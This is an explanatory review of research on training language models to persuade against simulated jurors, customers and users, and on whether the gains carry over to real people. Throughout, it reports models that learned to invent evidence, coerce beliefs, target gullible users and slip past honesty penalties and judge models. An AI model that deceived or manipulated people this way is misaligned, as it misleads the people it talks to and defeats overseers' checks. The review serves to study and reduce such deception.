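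After 100 updates of group-relative training, the prosecutors used over 25% more types of misaligned strategy per trial. Against the stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, and a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a back room. The trained prosecutor's first speech raised the juror's probability of guilt from 0.10 to 0.45. In its second speech, it cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was in the evidence.

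Honest methods also worked. Across 8,800 transcripts, Wei and colleagues calculated how strongly each strategy was associated with a higher final probability of guilt, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies with the strongest association, but logical appeals and anchoring also did well. This fits the argument about underspecified rewards better than a claim that persuasion requires lying. Models could earn the reward honestly or dishonestly, and training led to dishonest methods more often. These are correlations, though, and a prosecutor may invent evidence in response to how a trial is going.

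The habit carried over to two tasks the prosecutors hadn't trained on, persuading someone to view a house and giving nutrition advice. Both tasks come from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). A persuader trained to win one kind of argument may therefore become less truthful in others.

The prosecutor models may have invented some claims by mistake. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims and asked the models, at different stages of training, whether each claim was true according to the evidence. Models from later in training accepted more of the inventions as real. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked outside one. Asking outside a trial is the better test, because a prosecutor that calls its claim true in front of the judge may still be lying. Extra training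 raised the models' accuracy at spotting inventions to nearly 100%, but they still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

### The price of honest persuasion

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutors a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned the 11 misaligned ones. This reduced use of the banned strategies by 6.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on 614 transcripts free of misaligned strategies reduced it further. Both effects faded once training for opinion shift began. In one trial, the prosecutor wrote in its private plan that it would make no false claims, then invented a date for a letter in its speech and falsely said the letter had been checked against estate records.

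A penalty in the reward had a more lasting effect. The program subtracted 0.3 for each type of misaligned strategy that the judge model found. The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible reward for persuasion is 0.9, and three types cancel it. The table compares the changes over training, with 200 updates for the penalised versions and 100 for the others. In the last row, the prosecutor first learned from clean transcripts written by GPT-5.4-mini.

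| Reward | 4B: misaligned strategies | 4B: opinion shift | 8B: misaligned strategies | 8B: opinion shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift only | over +25% | +76% | over +25% | +132% |
| With penalty | −56.7% | +27.3% | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| With penalty, after clean transcripts | −72.1% | +31.0% | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalised prosecutors still became more persuasive, but gained only about a fifth to two fifths as much as the unpenalised ones. The comparison is rough because the versions started from different prompts and, in the last row, a different model. It also overstates how much persuasiveness prosecutors lose by being honest, since some of the unpenalised prosecutors' gain came from convincing a juror with evidence that didn't exist. In the stolen-clothes case, a penalised prosecutor used the real evidence and still raised the probability of guilt to 0.82 after two rounds.

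The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One reason may be that it counts types of strategy rather than individual lies. A prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence receives no further penalty for inventing five more. Penalizing each invented claim would close this loophole, but Wei and colleagues didn't test that.

The method also depends on the judge, which is the same model as the juror. A prosecutor that found a kind of lie this model doesn't recognise would win the juror's belief and avoid the penalty. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on 30 transcripts, taken either before any training or halfway through penalised training. However, they were reviewing the judge's verdicts rather than reaching their own, which tends to raise agreement. The method showed similar results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror, so it doesn't depend entirely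 on one juror model.

### Lies that only a model would believe

The speech about the stolen clothes contains two kinds of lie. The surveillance video should fail to convince anyone who knows roughly when the trial took place, because the collection ends in 1913. The handwritten confession could convince someone without access to the evidence. A persuader that learned only the first kind of lie would be exploiting its training listener, and its skill would be of little use with people. The second kind is more dangerous because it could also work on people.

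Belief coercion, like the video, may work better on language models than on people. The same speech told the juror that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%. A language model that has to output a probability may simply copy a number it has just read, whereas a person would probably want to know where the number came from. Invented experts, such as the forensic document examiner made up by the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor, may fall somewhere in between. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* reports that language models give more weight to signs of credibility than people do, but an expert's opinion can sway people too. Most of El and Zou's examples are falsehoods that could also mislead people. A shopper can't tell from a pitch whether a watch case is silicone, and few readers would check a death toll.

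Wei and colleagues didn't sort the inventions by plausibility or test them on people. But the prosecutor models recognised inventions from late in training more easily than early ones, which suggests that training made blatant inventions more common. That makes sense because the juror was told that all evidence is true, so a subtle lie earned no more reward than an obvious one.

### Would more faithful listeners help?

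A simulated juror that reacted as people do would reject the video, and training would stop rewarding it. El and Zou make a similar point about training on real users, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. But a simulated juror that reacted as people do would also believe the lies that people believe, and there is good evidence that people believe many.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o talked with Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and argued either for or against it. The prompt allowed the model to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, and chance could explain the difference in size between these effects. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger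 than those against it. In a separate group, GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it lowered belief by 11.0.

A listener that perfectly reproduced these participants would therefore give a persuader little extra reward for lying against a conspiracy theory, but a persuader arguing for one could more than double its reward by making false claims. Persuasion training often assigns sides without regard to which is right, so this listener would give the persuader plenty of practice at lying effectively.

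Experiments with rewards based on human judgments also suggest that rewarding persuasion makes models less truthful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model based on Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers. One of their reward models was trained on human evaluations of such arguments. People given three minutes per question approved of the trained model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick and fabricate evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports greater indifference to truth after training on human preferences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that methods that made models more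 persuasive to people also made them less accurate.

A simulated audience that faithfully represents real people would include some who are unusually gullible. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, only 2% of simulated users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with the rest. A test on the average user could easily miss this. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

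Developers could make the listener harder to fool than a person, for instance by showing it the product description. This would penalize invented details, but the listener would no longer represent a shopper who hasn't seen the description. It seems better to let the listener react as people do and check the truth separately, as Wei and colleagues' penalty does. Abdulhai and colleagues check the listener's beliefs instead of the persuader's sentences. In their house-selling task, a model estimates what the buyer believes about features such as the garage, and the program compares that estimate with the facts. This can catch a seller who misleads without stating anything false. Training with a penalty on deception reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

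Another option is to let the listener find out what happened before it gives its rating. *RLHS* (2025) gives evaluators simulated outcomes of a model's advice before they rate it, and reports that training on these ratings made the advice more useful than training on immediate reactions did. Costello and colleagues' results suggest this could work for persuasion too. When a second conversation corrected false claims made by a modified GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points and ended up below where it had started. If a persuader's reward came after such a correction, lying would lower it.

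All these remedies require someone to know the truth. Someone can know it about a watch case, a house or a trial with a list of evidence. But on a question such as whether a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment, a developer can check the statistics in an argument but often not its conclusion.

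## Do the gains carry over to real people?

None of the persuasion experiments described so far measured whether training on simulated listeners makes a model better at changing real people's opinions. El and Zou came closest by having people compare product pitches, and found a small preference for the trained model's writing. A comparable test of writing assistants found no improvement after training with models role-playing as users, but a clear improvement when the simulated users had learned from real users' messages.

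### What a proper test needs

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a simulated audience and wants to know whether it now persuades people better. The developer keeps a copy from before the training and lets chance decide which version each participant talks to. Participants rate their own agreement with a claim before and after the conversation. The result is

transfer to people = average shift with the trained version − average shift with the untrained version

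A test of the trained model needs to include the untrained version for comparison, because ordinary chat models already persuade people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political issues, two Llama models with no special persuasion training moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points out of 100. If a developer tested only the trained version and it moved people by 8 points, the training might have contributed almost nothing. Participants also need to be randomly assigned to the two versions, because otherwise the trained one might get people who are easier to persuade.

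The opinions also have to be the participants' own. Someone playing a character gives up nothing by agreeing, and may agree because the character's description suggests it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* compared people using their own values with people assigned values in a policy game. Those using their own values were harder for o3 to persuade when it couldn't see the values, but easier when it could. The samples were small, but role-play evidently doesn't always bias the result in the same direction.

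Such a test needs a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, each version needs roughly

16 × (standard deviation of the shifts / difference between the versions)²

participants. The gap between the two clusters of human listeners that Moore and colleagues found is enough by itself to give a standard deviation of about 20 points. If training added 2.3 points, each version would need about 1,200 people. Adjusting for participants' starting opinions would lower this number, but a survey of forty people would still be far too small. Asking people to compare two versions side by side takes many fewer participants, which may be why researchers have mostly done that instead.

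Two more studies tested trained systems on people. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) built a system that urges residents to evacuate during a wildfire. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained writing assistants on different simulated users. The table compares the human tests with the standard above.

| Study | Same model before and after simulated training? | How people met the versions | What the test measured |
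|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Yes | Everyone compared both, in random order | Preference between two product descriptions |
| Suh and colleagues | Yes | Everyone compared two assistants drawn at random | Preference between two answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, the system learned from recorded dialogues | Everyone talked to three systems, in random order | Decisions of characters that people played |
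| Han and colleagues | No, only the trained version | People only read the conversations | Readers' guesses about a model's opinion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No, the training used human conversations | Chance decided | Participants' own opinions |

No row in the table meets the whole standard. Tests on other language models can't establish that the gains carry over to people. Liu and colleagues showed that their persuader also succeeds with models it wasn't trained on, but those models may share weaknesses that people don't have. Wei and colleagues list the lack of human jurors as a limitation of their study.

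### Reading a conversation is not being persuaded by it

The check that Han and colleagues ran on ToMAP is easy to mistake for a human test of the persuader. The experts who inferred the listener's final answer from the dialogue were right 78% of the time. The 100 conversations included 20 for each of the five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time, which gives

kappa = (0.78 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.725

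This is good agreement, and Han and colleagues treat it as support for using language models as listeners. But a reader can see that the listener accepted an argument and still find the argument absurd. Kappa would be 1 if the experts recognised every concession, even if none of them had changed their own mind.

The experts also saw no conversations with the untrained model, so the check can't show any effect of training. The same effort would have produced a rough test of whether the gains carry over to real people if the experts had rated their own agreement with each claim before and after reading, and half of them had read the untrained model's messages. That test would still have missed part of the effect of a conversation, because the model would have been answering somebody else's objections.

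### Product pitches that people preferred

El and Zou tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real people after training it on the choices and comments of simulated customers. They recruited two groups of 20 people, one to compare pitches for 25 electronics products and the other for 24. In each question, participants saw a pitch by the trained model and one by the original model, and chose which would make them more likely to buy the product. Each survey also had two attention checks that told participants to pick a particular option. El and Zou removed the one person in each group who failed, which left 38 participants.

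Real people chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred the same model in 55.9% of comparisons. El and Zou call this strong transfer from simulation to reality.

The match is encouraging, but partly luck. Even if every choice were independent, the 95% interval for the human result would run from about 53% to 59%, so the true human preference could be anywhere from half to one and a half times as strong as the simulated one. The questions also differed. The prompt told simulated customers they had come across two products and would buy one, whereas people compared two descriptions of a single product.

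El and Zou did treat every choice as independent, and on that assumption a result this far from 50% would come up by chance about once in 6,400 tries. But 19 people judged each pair, and they probably often agreed about which pitch was better. With ρ for the correlation between two people's choices on the same pair, the 925 choices carry about as much information as

925 / (1 + 17.9 × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.15, this is only about 250, and the result is on the edge of statistical significance. A correlation that high would mean that the trained model's share of the votes typically varied between about 37% for some products and 75% for others, which is quite possible when one pitch in a pair happens to be better written. El and Zou don't report the votes for each product. The preference is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

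The survey result is also a preference between adverts, and many people can share a weak preference. If the trained model's pitch were slightly better for every product, it could win every comparison but barely increase sales. Survey participants spent no money and had no existing opinion about the product for the pitch to change.

The test covers one model, one training method and one of the paper's three domains. El and Zou did not test the election statements or social media posts on people, though they found more invented numbers there. The sales result also cannot show whether people reward dishonesty, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches for misrepresentation. At that rate, a set of 49 would contain about one such pitch.

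A single pair of matching numbers can't establish that simulated gains predict human ones. A better test was possible in El and Zou's study because the simulated gains varied. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, winning 50.5% of comparisons, while its social media posts won 57.5%. If people had also shown little preference for the trained pitches but preferred the trained posts, the result would have shown that the simulated audience could distinguish useful training from useless training.

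### An assistant that only simulated users liked

Suh and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with a less encouraging result. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to assist users rather than persuade them, but the training resembled that in the persuasion experiments. The model talked to a simulated user and learned by group-relative training, with two judge models scoring each conversation.

Only the simulated user differed. One version was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, prompted to role-play a person who wanted help. The other was the same model, trained to produce the messages that real users had typed in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The trained version is less tidy because it leaves things out and phrases requests ambiguously, as people do.

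In the human test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, on a topic they chose and knew something about. For at least five turns, they saw answers from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that answer. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100 with different simulated users, followed by each trained assistant's share of wins against the original.

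| Test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Score with another fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Wins on WildBench, judged by other models | – | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Wins with people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the score by 20 points when tested with that same role-player, but people showed no clear preference for the trained model. The 95% interval for their preference runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so it doesn't exclude a small improvement. The interval comes from resampling whole conversations, which accounts for the similarity between one person's choices. El and Zou's analysis doesn't account for this.

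The assistant trained with the role-player also gained 12 points with two simulators it had not encountered in training, both fitted to real users (middle rows). This is weaker evidence of general improvement than it seems, because the scores came from the same judges that supplied the reward during training, and the assistant may have learned what those judges liked. The improvement was much smaller on WildBench, a set of real user requests judged by three other models, and it disappeared with people. WildBench also covers a wider mix of requests than the writing tasks, so the change of judges may not explain all of the decline there.

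The fitted simulators did correctly predict which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. They scored the assistant trained on human messages much higher than the one trained with the role-player, and people preferred it in 57.3% of comparisons. A good simulator of people may therefore be useful for choosing between two trained models even when it overstates how much either has improved on the original.

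Better prompts helped somewhat. When Suh and colleagues started the role-play from real opening messages, the trained assistant's win rate against the original on WildBench rose from 55.4% to 59.9%, and adding personas raised it to 61.3%. Neither version matched the fitted simulator, and neither was tested with human users. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant gain, but enlarging the fitted simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. A larger model presumably writes more fluently in either case, but only the fitted one also learns to imitate human messages more closely.

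It isn't clear how far this applies to persuasion. People who want help with a blog post cooperate with the assistant, while people who disagree with a persuader may not. On the other hand, Suh and colleagues' simulated users only write the user's side of the conversation, and separate judges supply the reward. In most persuasion training, the simulated listener both writes the replies and supplies the reward. Unrealistic reactions therefore distort both the persuader's practice conversations and its reward, so realism may matter even more.

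### Choosing an operator for a wildfire

Developers also use simulated audiences to choose between persuaders. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their scenario, a fire department operator phones one of ten residents and tries to get them to leave. The residents include Bob, who doesn't want to stop working, and Mary, a 77-year-old with arthritis and a small dog.

DiPS chooses one of five speaking styles before each reply, and GPT-4o-mini then writes the reply in that style. DiPS bases its choice on estimates of how likely each style is to lead to an evacuation. It learned these estimates from recorded dialogues, most importantly from an exercise in which people played operators and experimenters played the residents. DiPS didn't practise on a simulated audience, so its results can't show whether gains from such practice carry over to real people. But Zhang and colleagues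 tested it on simulated residents and then on people, along with two simpler operators. One had only a short prompt, and the other also had example lines from the recordings.

The next table shows how often the resident agreed to leave. Zhang and colleagues gave each character equal weight when averaging the human results, even though some characters had many more players than others, so the last column also gives the raw counts.

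| Operator | Simulated residents | Human players, average over characters | Human players, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 81% | 74% | 42 of 54 |
| Prompt with example lines | 78% | 68% | 35 of 54 |
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 44 of 54 |
| All three | 74% | 74% | 121 of 162 |

The overall rates are identical for simulated residents and real people, but the operators rank differently. A developer who had tested only on simulated residents would have discarded DiPS, the operator that did best with people.

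The differences were larger for single characters. Simulated Mary agreed in all three conversations with the example-line operator and in none of three with DiPS. Of the eight people who played Mary, two agreed with the example-line operator and seven with DiPS. Simulated Bob agreed in all three conversations with the short-prompt operator and in one of three with DiPS. When people played Bob, he agreed in one of three conversations with the short-prompt operator and in all three with DiPS.

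DiPS beat the short prompt by only two conversations out of 54 among human players and lost to it by five out of 27 in simulation, so chance could explain much of the reversal. The match in overall rates also depends on leaving out the tenth character, Michelle, who believes her house is well prepared for the fire. Simulated Michelle agreed only once in nine conversations, and including her lowers the simulated rate from 74% to 68%.

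One likely reason for the differences is that the prompt instructs simulated residents to agree clearly once the operator has dealt with their concerns, and to stop asking for details after that. Real people had no such rule. The operators succeeded in 77% to 84% of conversations when people behaved roughly as scripted, but in only 47% to 60% when people made new demands or behaved unexpectedly. Ross, a driver stranded with elderly passengers, needed a vehicle, but the operators often reassured him without offering a workable plan.

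Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the simulated residents to include such needs. In the new simulation, DiPS came first with 92%, followed by the short prompt with 88% and the example lines with 78%, the same order as with real people. However, the researchers already knew that order when they made the changes, and they improved DiPS's prompts at the same time. They didn't test the new versions on people. DiPS's lead over the short prompt was again two conversations, this time out of 50.

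The human players were also acting out a role. They picked a character, read its description and reported whether the operator had convinced them, but a person playing Mary doesn't actually have to leave a house. The study compares a language model playing Mary with a person playing Mary, and we don't know which is closer to a real 77-year-old on the phone.

### Learning from people instead

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem of unrealistic listeners by collecting human reactions first. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to language models about political issues and rated their own agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly assigned the model and method each person got, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

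To improve the persuaders, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from a dialogue how far the person's belief would change, using 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o on 707 issues. They used this reward model to select replies rather than for reinforcement learning. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

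This added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, or about a third, for Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. It made the smaller model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which already moved people by 9.8 points without it, gained only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

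By comparison, plain reinforcement learning in ToMAP raised the training listener's shift from 8.4 to 14.7, a 75% increase. The methods and topics differ too much to compare the results directly, but gains will probably be smaller with people than with the listener that supplied the reward.

Selecting replies in this way also made the Llama models less accurate. The share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

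The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims, but its effect on opinions was, if anything, slightly smaller. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the rest of the gain must have come from something else.

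In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, forbidding the model from making false claims cut its effect by more than half when it argued for the conspiracy. Perhaps a model can usually find enough true evidence to argue for an ordinary policy, but not for a conspiracy theory.

A reward model fitted to human reactions is in effect another simulated listener, though it predicts a shift in opinion without playing a person. A developer could use it to train a persuader by reinforcement learning, as other developers use role-playing listeners, and it would be based on better evidence of what moves people. The persuader could still exploit its errors, because the reward model learned from GPT-4o's ordinary messages and might misjudge the odd ones that a persuader produces late in training, as the small judge did in Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue experiment. Using the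 reward model only to choose among a dozen replies limits this risk, because the persuader can then send only what it might have written anyway.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that supervised training on persuasive data made a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended) more persuasive to people by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, had an effect of −0.01. Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found the reverse, with no significant gain from imitation and a clear one from using a model of what persuades.

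Part of the disagreement may come from sample size. The newer comparisons involved a little over 300 people each, so the result for preference optimisation is compatible with anything from a loss to a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers didn't preregister the study, though they say they fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Neither experiment rewarded a persuader for shifting the views of a role-playing listener.

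### The same length, and a month later

Experiments that meet most of the standard are feasible. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to a human or an AI persuader and measured the participants' own opinions on British policy issues. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. In a further experiment, participants could give real money to Save the Children, and AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers. The AI persuaders were prompted commercial models, not models trained on simulated listeners, but a developer could use the same design to compare the two versions of a trained persuader.

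Such a test would have to account for length. The AI persuaders wrote 294 words per reply on average, and elite debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the AI to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a human would take to type, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than coached debaters. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. But it suggests that longer messages may help persuade both people and models. If so, the long-winded persuaders that Cheng and You trained might also do better with people, for a reason that has little to do with the quality of their arguments. Comparing the two versions once at their natural length and once at equal length would separate the effect of length from the effect of better arguments.

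Surveying people again later would also help. Simulated listeners give their rating as soon as the conversation ends, so training on them can't favour arguments with lasting effects. In the 2025 experiments, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their views a month after talking to GPT-4o.
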